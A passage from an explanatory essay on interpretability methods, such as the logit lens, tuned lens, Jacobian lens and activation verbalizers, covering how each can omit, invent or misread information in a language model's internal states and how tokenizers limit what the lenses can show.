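# How translation layers distort what we read from a neural network's internal states

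## What stands between an internal state and its reader

A translation layer is anything that turns a neural network's internal state into a form that a person can read, see or hear. People need one because networks compute with long lists of numbers, and nobody can tell from several thousand decimals that a model is working out a question about spiders. A researcher who wants to trace an error, or to check whether a model treats a situation as a test, reads the layer's output instead, so its omissions, false additions and distortions carry over into the researcher's conclusions.

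### One sentence inside a language model

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, gives the example of asking a model from the openly available Qwen family, "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" The model answers correctly without writing out any intermediate steps. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so if the model uses the concept of a spider to reach its answer, it does so somewhere in its internal states.

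The text enters as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, often a word or part of a word. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives a vocabulary of 151,643 regular tokens. If each word of the question is one token and the question mark is another, the question has eleven tokens. The model looks up each token in a table, called the embedding, and gets back a vector, a list of numbers. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) lists 3,584 numbers per vector and 28 layers for the vectors to pass through in the 7-billion-parameter model, which takes its architecture directly from Qwen2.5.

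A layer is one round of computation. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens in each round of a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Every position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream. A layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back onto it:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

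Here x is the vector, l is the layer number and f is what the layer computes. Part of f is attention, which copies information from one position to another. This is how the vector at the question mark can hold information about webs. Each position receives information from earlier tokens but not later ones, so the vector at "webs" is the same whatever words follow. The rest of f is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately.

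An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position. With one activation per layer at each position, the eleven-token question produces 11 × 28 = 308 of them, about 1.1 million numbers in all. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the activation at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A standard function converts the scores into probabilities, the software picks a token (say, "eight"), and the model runs again with that token appended.

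The network itself turns numbers into words only at the unembedding, its final step. For any earlier state, researchers have to supply the translation. This is harder because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, the residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating every vector in it and adjusting every matrix that touches it to match changes the individual numbers but not the model's behavior. So the 212th number in an activation need not mean anything by itself, and a translation that fits one layer may not fit another.

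### From numbers to something legible

Vocabulary projection, the translation layer that needs the least computation, applies the network's unembedding to an activation from a middle layer and produces a ranked list of tokens. Anthropic describes the output of the Jacobian lens, a newer related method, as a list of words that one can simply read. Feature labels require more steps. A second network splits the activation into a few components from a learned dictionary, and a person or a language model then writes a short label for each component after looking at the inputs that activate it most.

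Some translation layers produce images or sound instead of text. Image generators turn the activity of a vision model, or of a human brain in a scanner, into a picture. Vocoders, programs that synthesize sound from a compact description of it, make the internal states of audio models audible.

A verbalizer is a language model that receives an activation and writes prose about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) pairs a verbalizer with a reconstructor, a model that tries to rebuild the activation from the prose alone. Summarizers fit the definition more loosely, because they condense reasoning that a model has already written out instead of describing an activation. They also stand between a reader and a process that the reader does not see.

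Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue for verbalizers partly because vocabulary projections and feature dictionaries can only express an activation as a weighted sum of items from a fixed list. This is a real limit, but it also offers some protection. A verbalizer can write any sentence, including an anecdote with no basis in the activation, whereas a ranked list of tokens cannot contain an anecdote.

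### Omission, addition and misreading

A state that takes one of four equally likely values, such as dog, cat, car or bus, carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits, because identifying the value takes two yes-or-no answers.

A translator that can output only "animal" or "vehicle" passes on one bit. The reader learns which pair the value belongs to but has to guess within the pair, so no reader can name the value correctly more than half the time. This is omission, where the translation leaves out something the activation contains.

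Another translator outputs "brown dog", although the state held no colour. The word "brown" came from the translator's prior, which is the output its own training leads it to produce by default. Perhaps its training data contained many brown dogs. This distortion is addition, in which the output states something the activation does not contain. When the addition is a fluent claim in prose, researchers call it confabulation.

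A state of two binary digits can illustrate misreading. The first digit is 1 for animals and 0 for vehicles, and the second distinguishes the two members of each kind, so dog is 10, cat is 11, car is 00 and bus is 01. A translator that reads the digits in the wrong order turns the dog's 10 into 01 and outputs "bus". The state still contains all the information, but the translator has read it in the wrong coordinates. Cat and car still come out right because swapping the digits of 11 or 00 changes nothing, so a spot check on only those two would miss the error.

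| Translator | Output for "dog" | Bits passed on | How often a trusting reader names the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "dog" | 2 | always |
| Animal or vehicle only | "animal" | 1 | half the time, by guessing |
| Adds a colour | "brown dog" | 2 | always, with an invented colour |
| Swaps the digits | "bus" | 2 | half the time |

Counting bits detects only the omission. The invented colour removes no information, and neither does the swap, because it is perfectly consistent and a reader who knew about it could undo it. In *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) describes the same problem in a full-scale language model. One can imagine a model that performs exactly the computation of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but rotates its vectors at every layer. All the information would survive, but projecting the vectors onto the vocabulary would produce nonsense.

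### What the reader can learn from the text

The bits in the table are mutual information. I(A;B) is the number of bits by which knowing B reduces one's uncertainty about A. Call the state H, the translated text Z and the reader's conclusion Y. If the conclusion depends on the state only through the text, the three form a chain, H → Z → Y, and the data-processing inequality holds:

I(H;Y) ≤ I(H;Z)

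In words, no amount of thinking about a translation can extract more about the state than the translation carries. The proof is short. Expand the information that Z and Y jointly hold about H in two orders:

I(H;Z) + I(H;Y|Z) = I(H;Y) + I(H;Z|Y)

The bar means "once the reader knows". The second term on the left is zero, because Y adds nothing about H once the reader knows Z. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. We can also use it to put numerical bounds on how often a reader can be right.

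The chain is an assumption, though, and it often fails in practice because most people who read translations of activations have also seen the prompt. The prompt gives them a second source of information about the state, so they may reach correct conclusions that did not come from the translation.

The inequality also doesn't limit how long the text is or how detailed it looks. A state that carries 2 bits can produce two hundred words about a particular dog, its owner and the weather. At most 2 bits of that concern the state, and the rest comes from the prior. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found in controlled experiments that verbalizers' descriptions often reflect what the verbalizer learned in training rather than what the model under study knows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a milder case. When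 the input mentions a historical dynasty, their verbalizer may name a specific king of that dynasty who appears nowhere in the input. The theme is right but the king is made up, and the text doesn't show which is which.

### Present, conveyed, used

"The model is thinking of a spider" can mean that the activation contains information about a spider, that a translation layer passes that information on, or that the model uses it. People regularly confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

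It is usually unremarkable that a model's internal state contains information about its input. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied the data-processing inequality one step earlier, to the passage from a sentence S into BERT, a language model from Google. For any property T of the sentence, such as which word is the subject, the model's vectors can hold no more information about T than the sentence does. If no two sentences share the same vectors, one can in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so they hold no less either, and I(T;S) = I(T;BERT(S)). The vectors then contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does, which Pimentel and colleagues called a cynical result.

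Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of the earlier assumption that the vectors are unique. They showed that in the transformers behind modern chatbots, with random starting weights and ordinary training, different prompts give different vectors at the last position with probability one. Deliberate choices such as rounding the numbers can break this guarantee, but billions of tests on six models found no two prompts with the same vector. Given the vectors at every position of a layer, their algorithm recovers the exact prompt. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) therefore treats efficient recovery as the remaining difficulty.

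In the strict sense, then, the question about webs already contains the answer "eight", and so does every layer after it. A more useful notion is the information that a reader with limited computation can extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines a measure of this information and shows that computation can increase it. For example, deciphering an intercepted message adds no information but makes the existing information usable. *Conditional probing* (2021) replies similarly to Pimentel and colleagues that a representation can help its reader without adding information. We build translation layers for the same reason, to make information that is already present easier to use.

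A translation layer may miss information that an internal state contains, so its failure to show something is weak evidence that the state lacks it. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text in which the phrase "when people say plasma" appears twice. At the second occurrence, the model correctly predicted "plasma", but the vocabulary projection ranked the word low until the very last layers. The model had kept the word available somewhere, either at that position or at the word's first occurrence, and the projection gave almost no sign of it.

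Reading an activation cannot show whether the model uses the information in it. Testing that requires changing the activation and observing the output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) did this in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, using tiny two-layer models trained on nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the latest one still open. A probe, a small model trained to predict some property from activations, recovered the nesting depth with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Deleting the directions that the probe relied on did not reduce the model's accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by 1.4. The depth information was not entirely unused, however, because further interventions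 inside the attention computation showed that depth and distance directions help determine where attention goes.

The pattern in larger models is similar but less clear. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split it into dictionary features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the gap shrank to 12% versus 8.5%, so the first result probably overstates the difference somewhat.

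A model can also fail to use information that is present in its own internal state. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-3B prompts that set one key to "apple" and another to "banana", with filler text in between, and then asked for the first key's value. On trials where the model picked a wrong candidate, a probe on the final layer found the right one 74% of the time, where chance would give 2%. They compare the information about the right value V in the state, I(V;H), with the information about V in the model's answer, I(V;A). The ratio I(V;A)/I(V;H) can never exceed 1, by the same inequality that limits a human reader, and in these failures it is far below 1.

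Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, swapping certain middle-layer vectors changed the count even though probes recovered little about the count from them. Swapping some final-layer vectors had no effect, although probes easily read the count from them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, their verbalizer's text for the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in that text, along with the related rhymes, had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then used the new rhyme in roughly half of the trials, most often ending the line with "mouse"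 or "house". They suggest that the other trials may have failed because of how the model represents the plan, which may matter most at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or because the reconstructor translated the plan imperfectly.

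## The logit lens and its corrections

Vocabulary projection is better known as the logit lens, a name from nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* that refers to logits, the raw scores a model gives to tokens. The two main repairs to the method, the tuned lens of 2023 and the Jacobian lens of July 2026, each remove one distortion but introduce another.

### From activation to word list

The largest GPT-2 model has 48 layers, 1,600 numbers in each activation and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In normal use an activation passes through all 48 layers. The model then normalizes it, which puts the 1,600 numbers on a standard scale, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, and turns the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax. The logit lens takes the activation hₗ as it leaves layer l and jumps straight to these last steps:

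lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(hₗ))

W_U has one row of 1,600 numbers for each token, and a token scores high when the activation points in the same direction as that token's row. A person then reads a list of tokens sorted by score.

The final activation is hₗ plus everything the later layers add. The logit lens sets those additions to zero, so its output is exactly what the model would predict if those layers did nothing.

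The list can be read as the contents of hₗ only if a concept lies along the same direction in that layer as it does at the output. For example, in a model whose activations have just two numbers, the row for "spider" might be (1, 0) and the row for "ladder" (0, 1). If layer 20 stores the spider as (0, 1) and a later layer turns it into (1, 0), the model still ranks "spider" first at the output. The logit lens ranks "ladder" first at layer 20, even though that layer represents the spider in different coordinates.

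nostalgebraist offered two reasons why GPT-2's layers might share coordinates anyway. Every layer computes x + f(x), so leaving the vector as it is comes easily and changing the basis takes work. Training also penalizes large weights, which favors many small changes over a few big ones. And the readouts did make sense. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with "oregressive" to complete "autoregressive". After "model with 175", one guess along the way was "million". The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense such as "Garland", and nostalgebraist claimed only that the lens shows some of what the activations hold.

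### Where the logit lens broke down

The logit lens works less well on some other models than it does on GPT-2. By 2021 nostalgebraist had found that it extracts little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and had tried to fix this by running the model's last layer before the unembedding. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, showed that this helps only partly. They also found that the lens fails on BLOOM and on a small model from the OPT family. In more than half the layers of those two models, the top-ranked token was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation. A reader therefore can't tell from the list of top tokens alone whether the lens is showing a prediction or repeating the input.

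Even where the lens gives sensible words, it favors some of them regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging the probability that the lens gives each token over a large sample of text, doing the same for the model's real output, and computing the KL divergence between the two averages. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the lens typically gives a token one sixteenth of the average probability that the model gives it. For comparison, the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, which differ about 75-fold in size, diverge by 0.0068 bits, which is a typical difference in probability of about half a percent.

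A bias of that size undermines the common practice of interpreting changes in the list from layer to layer as updates to the model's prediction. Some of the change comes from the bias fading as the activation nears the output. Anyone who knew which tokens the lens underrates could predict that their probabilities would rise on average in later layers, whereas a sensible forecaster's beliefs would not shift in a predictable direction.

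Belrose and colleagues also looked for the cause by comparing the covariance of activations, or how the numbers vary together, between every pair of layers in Pythia 12B. At layer 4, two dimensions appear with variance so large that they dominate all the others. With those two removed, the covariance changes gradually across layers, and layers further apart resemble each other less. But it often changes sharply at the final layer, whose coordinates the logit lens assumes.

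These results are for models from 2021 to 2023. Newer models may not fail in the same places, but the lens is still weak in early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) sorted the lens's top tokens by frequency and found that tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominate the early layers. This is probably because nearly all tokens in the vocabulary are outside the top thousand, so more or less random predictions would mostly be among them.

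### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed learning the missing translation from data. Their tuned lens puts an affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector, in front of the usual steps:

tuned lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

The matrix Aₗ converts layer l's coordinates into those of the final layer. In the two-number example, the trained matrix would turn (0, 1) into (1, 0), making "spider" the top prediction. The vector bₗ accounts for what the later layers add on average. The model's weights stay fixed while 250 training steps adjust Aₗ and bₗ to make the lens's probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible.

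In its inventors' tests, the tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth. It also passed a causal test, in which deleting the directions that most influenced the lens tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's own output.

The tuned lens corrects for differences in coordinates between layers, but its training also rewards any good guess at the model's final answer, even if the model hasn't computed that answer yet. If activations that hold "spider" usually lead to "eight", the best-fitting map predicts "eight" from them. A reader then wrongly concludes that the model had computed the number of legs at a layer where it had only identified the animal.

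In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) saw this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt that leads to the answer "red" through the intermediate step "Mars", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 (38% of the way through the model) onward. "Mars" appeared lower in the list in some layers. At a point in a poem where the model was about to write whitespace, the tuned lens listed whitespace, although the model was already preparing a rhyme.

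Studies disagree about whether the tuned lens's readouts in early layers reflect the activations or a constant bias. Gurnee and colleagues found that Aₗ does almost nothing in these layers. Without bₗ, the tuned lens gives nearly the same readout as the logit lens, so its advantage there comes from a vector that is the same for every input. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tested whether the tuned lens's early preference for common words comes from a bias introduced in training, and concluded that it reflects information in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues' test is more direct because it removes the constant and measures what is left, but it covers one model.

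### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues replaced the learned map with one computed from the model itself. It uses the Jacobian, written ∂h_final/∂hₗ, a table of how fast each number in the final activation changes when each number in the activation at layer l changes slightly. For an activation of 1,600 numbers, the Jacobian is a 1,600 by 1,600 matrix.

A nudge at position t can affect the output at t and at every later position t′, because attention carries information forward. The Jacobian also differs from one prompt to the next. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over all starting positions, all later positions and about 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

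Jₗ = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of (∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t)

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₗhₗ))

The result is one matrix per layer, which stands in for all later layers. If Jₗ is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. In the two-number example, changing the second number at layer 20 changes the first number at the output. Jₗ therefore turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), and the list again starts with "spider".

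The method averages Jacobians over many prompts because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with effects specific to that prompt. After averaging, a high-ranking word is one that the activation would tend to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts, though the model may never say it.

*J-Space* (2026) applied both lenses to the prompt about the web-spinning animal, using Google's 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. The logit lens showed "been", "not" and "a" in the middle layers, "spider" and "legs" after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it at the top. This is a single prompt, but it shows the kind of improvement the J-lens is meant to provide.

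### Does a derivative avoid the forecast?

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review written at Anthropic's request, Neel Nanda (2026) explains why the J-lens shouldn't include the results of later layers' computation as the tuned lens does. The tuned lens uses regression to predict the final layer from the model's current state. If that state represents basketball, for example, the prediction includes every association that later layers will compute. The J-lens instead uses a derivative, which measures the effect of representing basketball very slightly more strongly, a change too small to trigger that later computation.

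To check the argument on a toy case, let s be 1 when the text concerns a spider, which happens at one position in a hundred, and 0 otherwise. A later layer adds max(0, 10(s − 0.9)) to the "eight" direction, which works out to adding 1 for spiders and 0 for everything else. A regression line through the two cases has a slope of 1, so a spider activation scores as high for "eight" as for "spider". The derivative is 10 at spider positions and 0 elsewhere, so it averages 0.1. The J-lens therefore scores "eight" a tenth as high as "spider", which is close to the truth because the layer being read has not computed the eight.

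However, the toy case also shows that this is not guaranteed. With a steeper threshold, max(0, 100(s − 0.99)), the layer still does the same thing to both kinds of text, but the average derivative is now 1, the same as the regression slope.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, went further and derived a condition under which the two methods agree exactly. For a single number h with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution p, mean μ and variance σ², the slope of the distribution is p′(h) = −(h − μ)p(h)/σ². Integrating by parts then gives

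E[f′(h)] = −∫ f(h)p′(h) dh = E[f(h)(h − μ)]/σ² = Cov(f(h), h)/Var(h)

The left side is the average derivative, and the right side is the slope of the least-squares line. The same holds for vectors. So if activations were Gaussian, the J-lens would be a regression from each activation to the average of the final activations that follow, and Nanda's distinction would no longer hold.

Activations aren't Gaussian, as Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. A few numbers in a typical activation are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The s in the toy case is also far from Gaussian, since it takes only two values. The two methods can therefore still differ, but experiments are needed to show by how much in any real model. The tuned lens is also not exactly the regression in the theorem, because it is trained to match output probabilities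 rather than activations.

### What averaging throws away

Ostrow and colleagues have a complaint about the J-lens as well. An average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. They plotted both for four open language models to show how far apart they can lie. They then worked out what survives the averaging. For a direction v in the activation, the strength of the lens's response is a product of three factors:

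‖Jₗv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here, a is how strongly a small change along v affects the output on average. The other two factors range from 0 to 1 and measure how consistently the effect points the same way across later positions (ρ_τ) and across contexts (ρ_c). A document's topic scores high on ρ_τ because it keeps pushing the output the same way, while the current word's part of speech scores low.

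A direction can make the model more likely to say "yes" in half of all contexts and less likely, by the same amount, in the other half. The J-lens omits such a direction because its average effect is zero, even if the model depends on it heavily, and more data would not change this. Ostrow and colleagues also prove that a direction the lens favors can account for any share of the variation in the activations, large or small. Consistent with this, Gurnee and colleagues found that the few J-lens directions active at any one moment (typically about 25) explain at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would.

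Several groups have tried averaging less. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster and combines the eight matrices with separate weights. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs carries most of the effect, and that keeping only the top 10% to 20% of positions makes the lens markedly better at finding intermediate concepts. Ostrow and colleagues define a family of lenses tuned to effects that alternate from token to token and so cancel out in the ordinary average.

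### Measured against each other

To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to compute a known concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer. They counted a concept as found at k if it was among the lens's top k tokens at any layer. They then combined the results over a range of k into a single score, which would be 1 for a lens that always ranks the concept first.

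The J-lens performed best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step recall and word association, and large for multilingual prompts, order of operations, rhyme planning and misspellings. The tuned lens performed worst and found almost nothing in the word association and rhyme planning sets, where the next token at the chosen position is a period or a line break. Ten prompts were enough data for the J-lens matrix to outperform both other lenses.

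The order reverses when the task is predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens is best at every depth and the J-lens is worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues call this a feature, and they are right given what they want from the lens. Which lens is better therefore depends on what it is used for.

The test counts how often a lens lists a concept that is known to be present, but not how often it lists concepts that are absent. A lens could therefore score well even if most of its list is noise.

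The J-lens gives noise in roughly the first third of the model. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know whether early layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or whether they do and the lens fails to read it. One experiment points to a real change in the model. They fed the model input vectors that blended two country names in varying proportions, and tracked the activation without a lens. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38, where J-lens readouts begin to make sense, it snapped to one country or the other.

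Yan and colleagues attribute the problem to the lens instead. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from treating the later layers as linear and the activations as Gaussian are largest in the early layers and shrink toward the output. Both explanations can be true, so an empty readout at an early layer should be treated as very weak evidence about what that layer contains.

### Swapping the spider for an ant

A word on a list may still have nothing to do with how the model gets its answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping concepts. The J-lens assigns every token a direction in the activation, namely that token's row of W_U Jₗ. Take the directions for "spider" and "ant" as the two columns of a matrix V, find the amounts c of each in the activation, exchange the two amounts to get c′, and write the difference back:

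h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

The swap leaves everything outside those two directions unchanged. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6.

Over 50 two-step prompts of this kind, the matching new answer ranked first after the swap in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues also compared swapping the intermediate concept with swapping the answer directly. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If it had worked because the "spider" direction contains some "eight", the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

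They also built representations of the intermediate concepts without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept. They then split each representation into a part that J-lens directions can express and a remainder. The first part typically held 10% to 15% of the variance, yet swapping it redirected 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder redirected 28%, and only 6% when they also held the J-lens part fixed.

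The direction for a concept doesn't always work for every question that involves the concept. Another test swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across sixteen questions, such as what a country's capital or language is. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised that to 101. Countries worked best and numbers worst.

Ablation gives a similar ranking of the lenses. Removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept disturbed the output of two-step prompts about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. The older directions still work for intervention, but less well. Gurnee and colleagues themselves cite earlier work that redirected a model's answers by patching along logit-lens directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, therefore seems too harsh in concluding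 that the older lenses are largely useless for intervention.

### Nanda's replication

Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers the main results convincing. In his review, he explains that when a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves basketball, Chicago and other associations at the word "Jordan", before later text determines which are needed. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word at that point but a plausible later one. Unlike the logit lens, the J-lens counts effects on later words. In Anthropic's comparisons, J-lens versions restricted to the current position only slightly outperformed the logit lens.

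He still expects many false positives. Averaging Jacobians over ordinary text is crude and will produce noisy directions even for concepts that the lens can find. People will also misinterpret the words they see, and the list is limited to single tokens. He would use the lens to form hypotheses about strange behavior and other methods to confirm them.

He also argues that the noise harms interventions more than reading, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose the lens's direction for "spider" has a cosine of 0.7 with the direction the model uses. When reading, this shrinks the spider score to 70%, and the word may well stay at the top of the list. But removing the lens direction from a pure spider activation removes only 0.7² = 49% of the spider signal. Subtracting enough of the lens direction to remove the whole signal also adds an unrelated component about as large as the original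 signal. So a failed intervention is weaker evidence against a readout than it seems, and an odd result after a strong intervention may come from that unrelated component.

With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts and repeated the tests on new datasets. The results were mixed:

| Task | J-lens lead over the logit lens in reading, Sonnet 4.5 | Replication on Qwen 3.6 27B |
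|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | large | succeeded, in reading and in swaps |
| Misspellings | large | succeeded |
| Word association | modest | low scores, though relevant words ranked high |
| Two-step recall | modest | swapping the answer beat swapping the intermediate |
| Rhyme planning | large | failed |
| Arithmetic | large | failed |

The two-step result matters most because it is the spider case. On Qwen, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the smuggled-answer explanation, which Gurnee and colleagues had ruled out for Claude, remains possible for Qwen. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs like France and Paris, whose directions are already related. He suggests that experimenter error or a weaker model may explain the poetry and arithmetic results. These explanations are reasonable, but they are guesses. His replication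 does support the claim that the J-lens finds real intermediate concepts in a second family of models, in some tasks.

### The failure on GPT-2

A newcomer to the field tried the J-lens on two much smaller models, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and it did worse than the logit lens at almost every layer. The main measure was the rank each lens gave to the model's own top next token, over 60 prompts. The J-lens was worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. At the remaining layer the two were practically level, at 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens. In the early layers of the small model, the J-lens's median rank was in the thousands, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43 throughout. The code passed its checks, reproducing the logit lens exactly when Jₗ was set to the identity and giving derivatives that matched direct measurement.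 Fitting on 150 sequences instead of 30 made no real difference.

The experiment also exposed two ways a lens can get a good score it doesn't deserve, and these are more useful to know than the main result. One is to favor common tokens. Both lenses end with the same steps, which add a bonus to each token's score that depends on the token but not on the input. In GPT-2, this bonus has a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Since the correct next token is often a comma or another common token, a lens can get a decent rank from the bonus while ignoring the activation. With the bonus subtracted, the logit lens's rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The J-lens still lost at every layer, but the absolute ranks had clearly depended heavily on token frequency.

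The other artifact came from keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in Jₗ. The trimmed J-lens won at 7 of 11 layers, but it ranked only nine different tokens first across all 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The remaining entries belonged to two dimensions in which GPT-2's activations are known to be enormous, the same kind of outlier that Belrose and colleagues had found in Pythia. Selecting entries by size had kept ones that carried almost no information about the text.

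The main score is hardly evidence against the J-lens, because Gurnee and colleagues also report that it is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token in Sonnet 4.5. Stronger evidence comes from a second test, which scored the lenses on tokens up to five places ahead. A lens built from effects on later words ought to do well there, but the J-lens did worse on this test too, and in the medium model the gap widened with distance.

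But the logit lens was invented on GPT-2 and works unusually well there, which left little to correct. The GPT-2 models tested, with 124 and 355 million parameters, are also poor places to look for silent multi-step reasoning, and none of the tests looked for an unspoken intermediate concept. The failure refutes the idea that the J-lens improves on the logit lens in every transformer and for every purpose, but it provides little evidence about whether the J-lens can detect unspoken concepts, such as "spider", in Claude.

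The two artifacts are more likely to apply to large models than the verdict is. Common words rank high more easily, so a high rank for "big" or "nine" means less than a high rank for "spider". A simple safeguard is to check where the same word ranks in unrelated text. Gurnee and colleagues did this in an experiment where they told Claude to think about a concept while copying an unrelated sentence. When they left out the instruction to think about the concept, it almost never reached the top of the list.

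## Tokenizers and the claim that multilingual models think in English

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens all output tokens, so what they can show depends on how the model's tokenizer divides text. This matters for one of the best-known findings about language models, that they think in English along the way when working in French or Chinese. The first evidence for this was a list of tokens from a lens, and a lens that favors English tokens would produce some of that evidence regardless of what the model was doing.

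### How a tokenizer splits a word

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens. To build its list of tokens, developers usually start with single characters or bytes, join the pair that most often occurs side by side in a sample of text, add the result to the list, and repeat until the list is full. Frequent strings end up as single tokens, and in a mostly English sample, most of those strings are English.

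Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, give counts for Llama-2, a family of open models that Meta trained on text that was 89.7% English. They picked Chinese words that are one token long and have a one-token English translation, then translated them into other languages:

| Language | Words | Words that are a single token |
|---|---|---|
| English | 132 | 132 |
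| Chinese | 139 | 139 |
| French | 56 | 31 |
| German | 104 | 45 |
| Russian | 115 | 15 |
| Estonian | 99 | 1 |

The split is worse for scripts that the vocabulary lacks, because many tokenizers then fall back on bytes, the numbers in which computers store text. "Flower" is one token in Llama-2. The Amharic word for flower, አበባ, has three characters of three bytes each, so a tokenizer without the Ethiopic script splits it into nine tokens. The first token is a byte that also begins the characters of the Georgian, Burmese and Khmer scripts. A reader who saw a lens rank this token first would learn almost nothing about the word.

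### Concepts that span several tokens

A lens that scores single tokens can name a concept only if the concept has a one-token name. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the J-lens showed "blackmail" only as the fragment "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", so the reader had to guess the rest.

Numbers pose a similar problem because many tokenizers split them into digits. Nanda thinks a model computing with twenty-two probably has a direction for that number, which no single digit token would match. Even when Gurnee and colleagues swapped number words, none of their 48 attempts at normal strength gave the right new answer. They can't tell whether the model handles small numbers somewhere the J-lens doesn't reach or whether its directions for numbers don't line up with the tokens.

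The concepts a lens can show also depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary has a single token for 是什么意思, Chinese for "what does it mean". In Nanda's replication, this token and a few like it appeared in the J-lens readout on crossword clues, puns and other ambiguous text. A model without such a token could be in the same state without the lens showing it.

Gurnee and colleagues built two extensions for longer names. For the first, the template lens, they had Claude write short passages that each stop just before a chosen word w, for about 12,700 common words. They averaged the activations at the end of the passages for each word and computed

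t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

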